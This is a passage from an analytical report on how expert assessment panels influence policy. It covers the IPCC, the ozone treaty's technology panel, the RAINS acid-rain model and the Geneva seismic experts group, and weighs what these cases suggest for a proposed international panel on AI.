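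Hughes judges the IPCC's success by the convention, because the first report gave negotiators a common understanding of the problem. There is good evidence that the IPCC influenced wording and agendas. Governments made stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations their objective, and the IPCC had already worked out the emission cuts this would require.

It is harder to show that the report changed the decision to have a convention at all. Diplomats already had the idea in 1988, as the Assembly's request shows. A conference in Toronto that summer had called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions, the recent ozone treaty offered a template, and the Rio summit of June 1992 provided a deadline. Without the IPCC, governments would probably still have agreed on a convention, though perhaps a later or vaguer one.

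Governments also declined to make the emission cuts implied by the 1990 report, which estimated that holding carbon dioxide at its existing concentration would require an immediate cut of more than 60 per cent. The United States opposed binding targets, and developed countries agreed only to aim to return to their 1990 emissions by the end of the decade. The report therefore clearly reached the second level of influence and possibly the third, but there is little sign that it reached the fourth.

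### The 1.5°C report and net-zero targets

Keating notes that the fifth assessment, of 2013 and 2014, has received credit for informing the 2015 Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, with efforts to stay below 1.5°C. The 1.5°C figure owed more to diplomacy than to the assessment, which contained little research on it. Small island states had campaigned for the figure for years. After adopting it, governments asked the IPCC to study what it would entail.

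In October 2018, the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Net zero means removing as much carbon dioxide from the air as people still put into it. For 2°C, the corresponding date was around 2070. By converting a temperature limit, which no ministry controls, into a date for net zero, the report gave parliaments a target they could write into law.

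The link between an IPCC report and national law is easiest to trace in Britain. In April 2018 a minister announced that the government would ask its statutory advisers, the Climate Change Committee, to review the country's long-term emissions target once the IPCC had reported. The government made the request a week after the report was published. In May 2019 the committee recommended net zero by 2050, and by the end of June Parliament had adopted that target in place of the old one, an 80 per cent cut.

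This is good evidence that an assessment helped to change a decision. The case also resembles that of the American cities that adopted a new letter when they were already sending an old one, because British law already had a target, a committee and a procedure for revising the target. Without the IPCC's date, Parliament might well have tightened the target anyway but picked another year. Sweden had legislated for net zero in 2017, before the report. In the spring of 2019, school strikes and street protests were at their height in Britain, and the departing prime minister, Theresa May, wanted a legacy.

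The later targets are even harder to attribute to the report. China, Japan and South Korea all announced theirs within about five weeks in the autumn of 2020, which looks more like governments responding to one another than to a two-year-old report. It is also unclear whether the targets changed what countries did. Britain's emissions, for example, had already been falling for years as its coal plants closed.

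At the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018, most countries wanted to "welcome" the IPCC's report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. In the end, the conference welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to make use of it. All four objectors belong to the IPCC, whose plenary had approved its summary by consensus two months earlier.

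The episode suggests that governments can disown facts they have approved. A government that approves a sentence as an accurate account of the literature commits itself to very little, and it can resist the sentence as soon as it might support a demand for action. The report got no further than the lowest level of influence, judging by the conference text. But the dispute did not stop the British process, which was already under way and did not need Saudi consent.

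### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The IPCC's worst known mistake was a warning, in a chapter of its 2007 report on impacts, that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which is physically implausible for so much ice. The date came from a report by the conservation organisation WWF, which had relied on a magazine interview. Reviewers questioned the passage, but the authors kept the date.

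The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010, two months after hackers released emails from a British climate research unit and set off an argument about the honesty of climate scientists. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and IPCC chair Rajendra Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures.

The council concluded that the process had worked well overall. It also found that the editors who oversaw reviews needed more authority, that authors had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them, and that the IPCC had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. The IPCC adopted such a policy, tightened its rules on unpublished sources and created a procedure for correcting errors. In 2011 it added an executive committee to make decisions between plenaries.

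The mistake embarrassed the IPCC but did not drive away its main users, governments, which asked it for the 1.5°C report in 2015. The mistake also suggests that more reviewers would not have helped much, because the reviewers had done their job but nobody had the power to make the authors respond properly.

### Deadlock over the seventh cycle

The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and governments soon agreed to publish its synthesis report in 2029. They have not agreed on dates for the three working group reports. In October 2026, in Addis Ababa, they failed to set those dates for the sixth consecutive time (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026).

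The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the parties to the Paris Agreement carry out every five years. Hughes points out that the stocktake gave IPCC reports their first formal role in checking what countries had done. The second stocktake ends at the climate conference in late 2028. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four timetables proposed by the end of the Addis Ababa meeting.

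| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Options 1 and 4 would deliver everything before the conference. But the technical phase of the stocktake, which is the experts' part, ends in June 2028, and under all four options only the physical science report would be ready by then.

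Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists their stated reasons as scientific rigour, the burden of reviewing, and wider participation. These are real concerns for governments with few specialists, although the poorest countries, which have the fewest, mostly support the 2028 date. Oil exporters also have an obvious interest in a stocktake that draws on less science. We cannot tell from public statements which motive matters more.

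The disagreement has spread to business that used to be routine. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that governments at the March 2026 plenary in Bangkok could not approve the minutes of their last three sessions because they disagreed about whether to name the countries that had spoken. Saudi Arabia also wanted to delete the proceedings of a scientific workshop on tipping points from a progress report, arguing that attaching them would require line-by-line approval.

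The IPCC is also short of money, and on current trends its trust fund will run out by 2028. Governments met online in early December 2026 and agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session quotes a negotiator from Chad as saying that fewer than ten African countries had managed to take part. More than 30 had warned about unreliable electricity and internet connections.

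The plenary again put off deciding on the timetable, this time until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said in April that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, at least one of them will now miss the stocktake. Governments have much more reason to fight over the timetable now that the IPCC's work is more closely linked to a decision than they did when its reports fed into climate policy in general.

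The US government no longer takes part in the IPCC. President Trump's memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), directs agencies to leave 66 organisations, including the IPCC, its biodiversity counterpart and the climate convention. In practice the exit began in February 2025, when the administration kept its delegation away from a plenary in China. The administration has also stopped funding the IPCC and nominating authors, as E&E News reported in *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*.

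American scientists still take part in the IPCC. Universities formed an alliance to handle nominations, and Katherine Calvin, whom the administration dismissed as NASA's chief scientist, still co-chairs the working group on mitigation. But *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*, in Inside Climate News, counts 46 American authors in this cycle, compared with 210 in the fifth. That is still more than any other country has. The IPCC has therefore kept much of its American expertise but lost the involvement of the American government, which its elaborate procedure was meant to secure.

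### The argument over an "IPCC for AI"

In October 2023, the technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. A few weeks later, at the end of the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international expert panel on AI and named the IPCC as its inspiration.

One reason to copy the IPCC is that it gives rivals a common account of the facts. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that AI has plenty of research and some good reviews of it, but no process for scientists to work out what they agree on. He admires how IPCC authors settle disagreements by discussion instead of voting, and report any that remain in standard terms for uncertainty. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, take on the task. This would copy the IPCC's scientific process but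 leave out governments, even though Bommasani attributes part of the IPCC's credibility to their involvement.

Government ownership is the other reason, and the IPCC's record only partly supports it. Officials who help make a report learn from it, and some use it at home. But Katowice and the American withdrawal show that a government can approve a text and then reject its implications or leave altogether.

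The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American free-market think tank, opposed creating an IPCC for AI. CEI's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* repeats criticisms that the IPCC's reports are too pessimistic, that pressure to conform pushes sceptical views aside, and that governments can stack author teams with scientists who share their ideology. It also warns that an AI panel might end up approving advanced models before their release.

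The IPCC has never had the power to license anything, so its history gives no basis for the fear about approving models. The charge of pessimism doesn't fit the evidence well either, since a 2013 study by Keynyn Brysse and colleagues compared past climate projections with what followed and concluded that scientists had tended to be too cautious. Conformity is a more serious worry, and could be one cause of that caution. It would matter more for AI, where researchers disagree about basic questions such as whether people could lose control of advanced systems. Authors who had to agree on a single sentence about that might write one too weak to be of any use to ministers. They could publish the range of expert views instead, but ministers would then have to decide whom to believe.

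Speed is the most obvious difficulty. A seven-year cycle ending in December 2026 would have begun in December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT's release, and its outline would date from around then. Even the 1.5°C report, which was quick by IPCC standards, took about two and a half years from the decision to write it. Oweke defends the long cycles because they allow thorough review, but an AI panel would be reviewing findings about systems that companies had already replaced. The UN Panel on AI reports every year and has no government plenary.

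Political editing would probably also be worse for an AI assessment. In Berlin, delegates fought over charts that grouped countries by income. An AI assessment would have to cover which countries have the most computing power, which companies' safeguards failed and which armed forces use the technology. China and the United States would each have reason to remove some of that material, and a consensus rule would allow either to block it.

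Hughes's advice is for anyone designing a new panel, though she doesn't discuss AI in any depth. She recommends identifying at the outset who has the relevant knowledge and who will have to act on it, and involving both groups in the design. Governments should also build a duty to respond to findings into both the panel and the negotiations it serves. Climate negotiations didn't include such a duty until 2015, when the Paris Agreement created the stocktake, and there is no AI treaty to which one could be added.

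Her next lesson is that the choice of parent organisation affects which ministry sends the delegates. Most of the IPCC's national contacts work in environment departments or weather services, and some lack the authority to coordinate the rest of their government. A panel on AI could have the same problem if its contacts worked in digital ministries while defence and trade officials made the important decisions.

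Much of her report concerns participation by poorer countries. Paying for flights is not enough when authors have no access to journals, no research assistant and a poor internet connection. Some have dropped out midway for such reasons. She favours training and support that last for years. She also advises listening early to how different countries understand the problem. From the start, developing countries wanted the IPCC to treat climate change as a development issue, but its founders had framed it as a technical one.

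Hughes draws on more than 40 interviews and long observation of the IPCC, so she is a good guide to how it works. Her central claim that governments take up findings they have helped to produce is plausible, but it is untested because she has no comparison group. She also acknowledges that politics has entered every part of the IPCC's work as governments have invested more in it. An AI panel that followed her advice would see both greater uptake of its findings and more politics in its work. The ozone assessments are a useful comparison because governments act on them without approving them line by line.

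## The ozone assessment panels

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and as solvents for cleaning circuit boards. Under the original treaty, developed countries had to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. In London in 1990 the parties replaced that target with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

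### Three panels and a yearly timetable

The Scientific Assessment Panel reviews research on the atmosphere, and the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what ozone loss does to health and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (the technology panel) judges whether substitutes work and what they cost. Article 6 of the treaty requires the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years, using expert advice, so the panels know from the start which decision their reports will inform.

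The technology panel also answers questions between these reviews. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* sets out the timetable. The parties usually ask a question at their meeting late in the year. The panel replies by the following May or June, delegates question its members at a working group in June or July, and the panel revises its answer before the parties meet again to decide. A full cycle of the climate panel takes six or seven times as long.

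In November 2025, for example, the parties asked how much developing countries would need from the treaty's Multilateral Fund in 2027–2029. The panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) put the figure at between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion. Donors including Japan, Canada and the United States objected that the panel should have used countries' actual consumption rather than the maximum the treaty allows, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records. By November the panel had lowered its estimate slightly, to between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties settled on $695 million, of which $335 million was unspent money from earlier years. The total was little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate, even though the parties had requested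 the assessment and received it on time.

The technology panel and its five committees each have about 20 members. The committees cover foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, refrigeration, and medical and chemical uses. Many members are industry engineers. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, which contains the panel's current rules, requires members to serve as individuals and bars them from also representing a government. Members work by consensus, report minority views and meet without observers. Governments appoint the panel's members but do not edit its reports. Like the climate panel, the technology panel may not recommend policy, but it may make technical recommendations when the parties ask for them.

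### Parson's argument

Chemists first warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments argued for more than a decade before signing the ozone treaty in September 1987. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that when they signed, the ozone hole over Antarctica did not fit the existing models and might have had natural causes.

Edward Parson's history of the treaty, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), distinguishes scientific claims from authoritative assessments of them. Claims alone had little effect on negotiators, even when well known and well verified. Parson argues that assessments were crucial to the original agreement because they limited what negotiators could plausibly dispute. After 1987, the main force behind further cuts was a feedback between regulation and industry, which the technology panel helped sustain.

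Parson had set out the technical half of the argument in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002), which starts with two failed assessments from 1979. The Rand Corporation and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences each studied how far the United States could reduce its use of CFCs. Rand concluded that the country could cut use by at most 25 per cent, at any price, and the academy's figure was 50 per cent. Both relied heavily on information from industry, and advocates of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to dispute it.

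The organisers of the technology panel also needed industry's knowledge, but they began work in late 1988, when the treaty had already committed countries to a 50 per cent cut. Companies that used CFCs now needed ways to use less of them. The panel let their engineers work on this together, with protection from antitrust law, in groups for particular uses, such as solvents or refrigeration. Even the largest companies could not have assembled as much expertise on their own. Participants also learned where the market was heading and could win the respect of the best people in their field.

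Experts with a stake in the outcome may give self-interested advice. The organisers at first excluded CFC producers, which had a long record of obstruction, but admitted them in 1990. They also chose members whose interests conflicted. A company selling a substitute wanted a fast transition, while a company that would have to buy it wanted more time, and each knew enough to challenge the other's claims.

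The panel often reported that countries could cut further and faster than people had thought, and it usually turned out to be right or slightly too cautious. The parties tightened the rules, which gave companies a new reason to send their engineers to the panel. Those engineers also persuaded others in their industries to switch. The panel therefore influenced some factories without any government decision, and companies kept making cuts ahead of the legal requirements.

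According to Parson, the method failed under two conditions. When companies believed they could block further controls, they did not participate seriously, and the reports were technically weak. When a finding could make or ruin a particular company, participants withheld what they knew.

### Rival explanations

The ozone treaty had other advantages, any of which might account for its success. Few companies made CFCs, for example, and DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's supply. But the industry had been just as concentrated during the decade of deadlock. Concentration probably made the change quicker once the producers had decided to give up CFCs. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them, days after an American-led scientific review had confirmed that the ozone layer was thinning. The technology panel did not yet exist, so this decision is better evidence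 for the influence of atmospheric science than for that of the panel.

Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on substitutes had begun long before 1987 and made agreement easier. This helps explain why governments were willing to sign. It explains less about the later cuts, because the easiest large use to replace was in spray cans, and the United States had already given up that use. Refrigeration and solvents were harder, and the panel's engineers worked on uses of that kind.

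Trade measures and payments mainly explain why so many countries joined. The treaty restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and the London meeting created the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. China and India joined only after that. Neither explains why developed countries chose 1996 instead of 2000 as their own deadline.

Even those dates are not clear evidence of the technology panel's influence. In May 1989, before governments had received the panels' first reports, about 80 countries declared in Helsinki that they would phase out CFCs by 2000. Alarming new measurements of ozone loss also preceded the Copenhagen meeting. Parson has no comparison case of a treaty with the same science, trade rules and money but no technology panel. Without the panel, governments would probably still have phased out CFCs, but more slowly and with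 more exceptions for uses where industry said CFCs were irreplaceable.

*Ozone and climate governance* (2018) goes further and questions both whether science drives policy at all and whether its findings need to be presented in a single international assessment. Parson would agree that science alone did not produce the treaty, but differs on the value of an authoritative assessment. The long deadlock before 1987 does not settle this disagreement, because several assessments appeared during it.

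### One exemption, from request to decision

The panel's influence is easier to trace in small decisions than in the phase-out dates. Farmers use methyl bromide, a toxic gas, to kill pests in soil before planting. It also destroys ozone, so developed countries agreed to give it up by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. To get an exemption for a "critical" use, a country must show that doing without the gas would significantly disrupt a market, and that growers have no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.

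Argentina asked to use 45.3 tonnes of methyl bromide to fumigate strawberry fields in 2017. The methyl bromide committee provisionally recommended 35.71 tonnes. It reasoned that growers could, within two years, start covering the soil with films that hold the gas in, which would cut the dose from 26 to 15 grams per square metre. After the mid-year working group, Argentina argued that its growers needed longer. The committee allowed three years and raised its recommendation to 38.84 tonnes, according to the technology panel's presentation to the parties (TEAP, 2016). The parties granted that amount in October 2016.

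The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/9* then cut Argentina's allowance for strawberries to 15.71 tonnes for 2019, and *Decision XXXII/3* cut it to 4.35 tonnes for 2021. Such decisions bind farmers through national law. In the United States, for instance, the Environmental Protection Agency's rule for 2016 turned the parties' November 2014 decision into limits on production and imports.

Exemptions for methyl bromide do not always shrink. The New Daily (2015) reported that nine growers in the Australian state of Victoria were using nearly 30 tonnes a year to raise strawberry runners, the young plants that produced about 70 per cent of the country's strawberries. The growers said the alternatives would be financially crippling. Australia's allowance for 2022 was still 28.98 tonnes. The committee can judge whether an alternative works, but it cannot make anyone develop one.

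### Conflicts of interest over methyl bromide

Exemptions on this scale were unusual for the treaty. Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group, reported that 16 countries had requested exemptions for about 14,000 tons for 2005, almost 70 per cent of it for the United States. The parties had to hold an extraordinary meeting in March 2004 to deal with the requests.

The dispute drew attention to who sat on the committee. Experts on soil fumigation often work for growers or fumigant suppliers, or on research that one of them funds. Critics of the exemptions suspected members with these ties of protecting methyl bromide. Growers complained that the committee trusted alternatives that had worked in trials but not on their farms. The parties reviewed the committee's procedures and in 2012 adopted new conflict-of-interest rules for the whole technology panel.

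Members must now disclose their jobs, shareholdings, patents and paid research every year, along with any significant advice they give governments about the treaty. A member who withholds this information, for example because it is a commercial secret, may not take part in discussions on the subject. Three-quarters of the panel can vote to exclude a member from an area of work. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest, because the parties want members with different views.

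These rules apply to individuals, whereas Parson's safeguard was the balance of interests across a group. That balance was probably weaker for methyl bromide. Growers had no single replacement, so fewer companies stood to profit from a quick phase-out, and exemptions gave growers reason to hope they could keep the gas. Even so, the process did not collapse, though it was slower than it had been for CFCs. The American request for 2010 was down to 15.7 per cent of the country's 1991 level, according to the EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*.

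### How scientists detected new CFC-11 emissions

By 2010, countries were reporting that they had stopped producing CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly in insulating foam. Old foam and cooling equipment would keep leaking the gas for decades, but its concentration in the atmosphere should have fallen faster and faster. Instead, the decline slowed from 2013. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported that emissions had risen, probably because somebody was making CFC-11 again.

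Two networks measure the gas at 13 remote sites around the world. Researchers can calculate global emissions from the change in concentration and the rate at which the atmosphere destroys the gas. To find the source, they used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which polluted air from the mainland sometimes reaches. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how they used weather data to simulate the path of each plume. They traced the emissions mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

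NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives the estimates before, during and after the rise, in thousands of tonnes a year.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, plus or minus 6,000, between 2018 and 2019. This fall is better established than either year's level, which has a wide margin of error. Much of that uncertainty concerns how long CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere, and an error there would shift every year's figure in the same direction.

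At least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions came from eastern China. Nobody has located the rest, because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) note in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that China inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and found much less illegal production than the measurements implied. They attribute the later fall in emissions to stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere. Emissions had dropped before the end of 2019, so the pandemic did not cause the fall.

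This is one of the clearest cases of expert work changing behavior, although part of the decline may have started before the announcement. The regional data suggest that Chinese production began to fall during 2017 or 2018. The rest of the decline is unlikely to have happened without the announcement, because the official figures gave nobody a reason to look for illegal factories.

A review of existing literature could not have found the problem, because the countries' reports showed no production. The measurements did not depend on any government's honesty, and they later showed that the response had worked. The technology panel's industrial knowledge also helped a task force conclude that the gas had most likely gone into new foam, which releases it slowly, so probably much more had been produced than had escaped. Montzka and colleagues estimate that illegal production added between 90,000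 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 still stored in products.

The system was slow. The first report came about five years after the rise began. The system's success has also not persuaded governments to expand it. The parties could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations when they met in Kigali in November 2026. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas whose measured emissions exceed what countries report, and decided to request more analysis and encourage voluntary data sharing.

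### What AI has in common with ozone

Ho and colleagues list the ozone treaty's scientific panel among the models for an AI commission. The technology panel may be a better model, at least for questions about what companies can feasibly do. A few companies make the most advanced AI systems, as a few made CFCs, and their employees know things that outsiders do not. Some problems, such as how to protect a model from theft, are also narrow enough for a working group. The companies share an interest in preventing theft, and customers such as banks and hospitals could challenge any convenient claims by the companies about what is impossible. An AI panel would need strict disclosure rules, because many of the best-informed experts have ties to the industry.

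The most important condition missing in AI governance is a binding limit. Engineers joined the technology panel because their employers had to cut their use of CFCs and expected further cuts. No international agreement sets comparable limits on AI development, so a company that sent its best engineers to such a panel would mostly be helping governments restrict it. Parson thought even modest initial rules could start the feedback. If that is right, governments should adopt a first requirement, however weak, before they expect much from industry experts.

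Substitution is also harder in AI. Refrigerator makers did not care which gas they used as long as it cooled, but the AI capability that worries governments is often the one customers pay for. For example, an AI system that can find flaws in software is useful to both defenders and attackers, and no replacement is useful only to defenders. Companies also compete on the methods that an AI panel would need to discuss, and Parson found that such competition was one of the conditions under which experts withheld information.

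AI governance also has no obvious equivalent of the monitoring station at Gosan. CFC-11 drifts across borders and is the same chemical whoever made it, so Korean and Japanese stations could detect Chinese emissions without China's permission. Training an AI system releases nothing comparable. Outsiders may be able to see a data centre and estimate how much electricity it uses, but they cannot tell from that what the computers inside are doing.

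## The acid rain model and the nuclear test-ban seismic network

The stations that exposed illegal CFC-11 production had been set up by researchers to study the atmosphere, not to police a treaty. In two other fields, experts built tools specifically for governments. European countries used a computer model called RAINS to divide the work of reducing acid rain. The Group of Scientific Experts in Geneva designed and tried out a seismic network for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. Both groups also wrote reports, but governments relied mainly on the tools.

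### From equal cuts to critical loads

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power stations, factories and vehicles turn into acids in the air. In 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén warned in a newspaper article that Europe's sulphur emissions were acidifying rain and lakes far from their source. Most other industrialised countries thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. A Swedish delegate changed their minds by pointing out that fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents, according to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019), a history written partly by scientists who worked on the problem.

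Eleven countries then studied how sulphur moved across Western Europe. Their scientists drew up tables, known as blame matrices, showing how much of each country's pollution landed in each of the others. They reported in 1977 that emissions from other European countries measurably affected the air in every country in Europe. Two years later, countries on both sides of the Cold War signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution.

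The convention's first sulphur protocol, in 1985, required each party to cut emissions by at least 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that governments agreed on it without an integrated model. An equal percentage cut is easy to negotiate, but it ignores where the pollution lands and what it costs to prevent. Sulphur does far more harm to a lake on granite than to one on limestone, which neutralises acid.

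Industry and negotiators both asked for a sounder basis, and the critical load provided one. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines it as the highest annual deposition unlikely to harm ecosystems in the long term. Many scientists were sceptical at first because a simple chemical measure had to stand in for complicated biology. For example, the ratio of aluminium to calcium in soil water stood in for damage to tree roots. Opinion changed after a series of Nordic workshops for leading scientists and policymakers. In 1988 the convention's governing body decided to base its next negotiations on critical loads and asked every party to map its own.

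### How the model divided the cuts

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, developed RAINS. The model starts with each country's energy use and estimates its sulphur emissions. It then calculates where the wind carries them, how much sulphur lands in each part of Europe, and whether that exceeds the local critical load. It also estimates the cost of measures such as cleaner fuel or filters on power stations. *Acidification in Europe*, by Alcamo, Amann and colleagues, says users could enter an energy plan to see its consequences, or enter an environmental target to find the best distribution of cuts.

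Finding that distribution is an optimisation problem. Suppose country *i* emits Eᵢ tonnes and cuts xᵢ of them at a cost of cᵢ(xᵢ). A share aᵢⱼ of what it still emits lands in place *j*, where the permitted deposition is Lⱼ. The model looks for the cuts that

minimise Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ), subject to Σᵢ aᵢⱼ(Eᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ Lⱼ for every place *j*.

An invented example shows why the answer differs from country to country. Three countries each emit 100,000 tonnes a year, and some of it lands on one lake district that can bear 49,000 tonnes.

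| Country | Share landing on the lakes | Cost per tonne cut | Cost per tonne kept off the lakes | Equal cuts | Least-cost cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | €600 | €1,500 | 30% | 12.5% |
| B | 20% | €200 | €1,000 | 30% | 80% |
| C | 10% | €300 | €3,000 | 30% | 0% |
| Total cost | | | | €33 million | €23.5 million |

The lakes receive 70,000 tonnes, so deposition has to fall by 21,000. Equal cuts of 30 per cent would achieve this for €33 million. But it is cheapest to keep sulphur off the lakes by cutting in B. If B can cut at most 80 per cent, that removes 16,000 tonnes of deposition for €16 million. A can remove the other 5,000 by cutting 12,500 tonnes of emissions, for €7.5 million. C does nothing. (In the real model, with many sensitive areas and costs that rise as cuts deepen, countries would rarely get off so lightly.)

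The three countries together save €9.5 million, but B now pays €16 million instead of €6 million. The calculation doesn't show whether the others should compensate B. The result depends heavily on the cost figures. If A could cut emissions for €350 a tonne, keeping a tonne off the lakes would cost only €875 in A, and A would have to make the whole reduction by cutting 52.5 per cent. A therefore has a motive to exaggerate its costs, and B has a motive to check them.

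### The protocols of 1994 and 1999

RAINS became the official model for the second sulphur protocol, which governments signed in Oslo in 1994. They could not afford to bring deposition below the critical load everywhere, so they aimed to close about 60 per cent of the gap. The model could estimate the cost of meeting this target, but governments had to choose the target themselves.

The Oslo protocol set a separate limit on each country's sulphur dioxide emissions. By 2000, Germany had to cut its emissions by 83 per cent from their 1980 level, and Spain by 35 per cent. Politics also affected the timetable. Sweden and Britain both accepted cuts of 80 per cent, but Sweden had to make its cut by 2000, while Britain had until 2010.

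The Gothenburg protocol of 1999 set ceilings for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds, which together cause acidification, excess nitrogen in ecosystems and ground-level ozone. The optimisation was harder because nitrogen oxides contribute to all three problems, so the value of cutting them depends on what countries do about the other pollutants. Negotiators worked from RAINS scenarios but agreed on ceilings that were generally weaker than those in the central scenario. The model was still useful because IIASA could calculate the environmental effects of the weaker ceilings.

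IIASA's *The RAINS Model* claims that countries could not have negotiated the 1999 agreement without a model of this kind. IIASA is not a neutral judge of its own model, and governments had signed agreements with equal percentage cuts before. Without RAINS, they would probably have done so again and paid more for the same protection. On the four-level scale, RAINS counts as having changed a decision, because it changed how the cuts were divided between countries.

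The effect of RAINS on emissions is harder to establish. Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by at least 80 per cent from their peak, but in Eastern Europe substantial cuts began only when communist-era industry collapsed around 1990. The United States and Canada achieved a similar reduction between 1980 and 2015, and the American government used emissions trading between power plants instead of an integrated model. This suggests that RAINS contributed little to the size of Europe's decline. It doesn't show that RAINS was unnecessary, because European countries had to agree with one another, whereas a national government can impose a trading scheme. European ammonia emissions have fallen by only 20 to 30 per cent, although the same model and protocol covered them. Most ammonia comes from farming, where governments were less willing to act.

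### Why delegations trusted the model

The United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded IIASA in 1972 for scientists from East and West to work together, so neither side could easily dismiss RAINS as the other's product. Delegations' access to the model's inputs probably mattered even more. Governments supplied their own emissions data and critical load maps. Modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow calculated how pollution travelled, and a network of monitoring stations measured what arrived. The parties agreed in a separate 1984 protocol to pay for this work.

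According to Grennfelt and colleagues, countries and industry groups could recheck the data and use it to develop their negotiating positions. Industry often criticised the results. The British government also funded an analysis of the model's uncertainties by Suutari, Amann and colleagues, *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe*.

A drawback of trusting the model was that governments concentrated on the damage it measured. The calculations for the Gothenburg protocol dealt almost entirely with ecosystems, although a Swedish study for a UN conference in 1972 had already estimated how many deaths sulphur emissions caused. Human health became the main concern only after about 2000, when large studies linked fine particles to early death. The evidence on health was much weaker before then, so the model was probably only part of the reason for the delay.

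### The Group of Scientific Experts

Explosions in the air scatter radioactive debris that other countries can detect, but a well-contained underground test may look like a small earthquake. Experts from East and West met in Geneva in 1958 and discussed a network of about 170 monitoring posts. They expected that some tremors would still need inspection, around 20 a year by Soviet estimates and around 100 by American ones. Governments never built the network. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

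*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a talk by a former member of the Group of Scientific Experts, traces the Group's origin to another meeting of experts in Geneva, in July 1973. Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left convinced that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. Sweden proposed one, and the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group in July 1976. Its task was to specify a worldwide system of seismic stations, communication links and data centres.

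Both superpowers sent experts, and the Group worked by consensus. The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) made an exception for appendices of national research results, which not everyone had to endorse.

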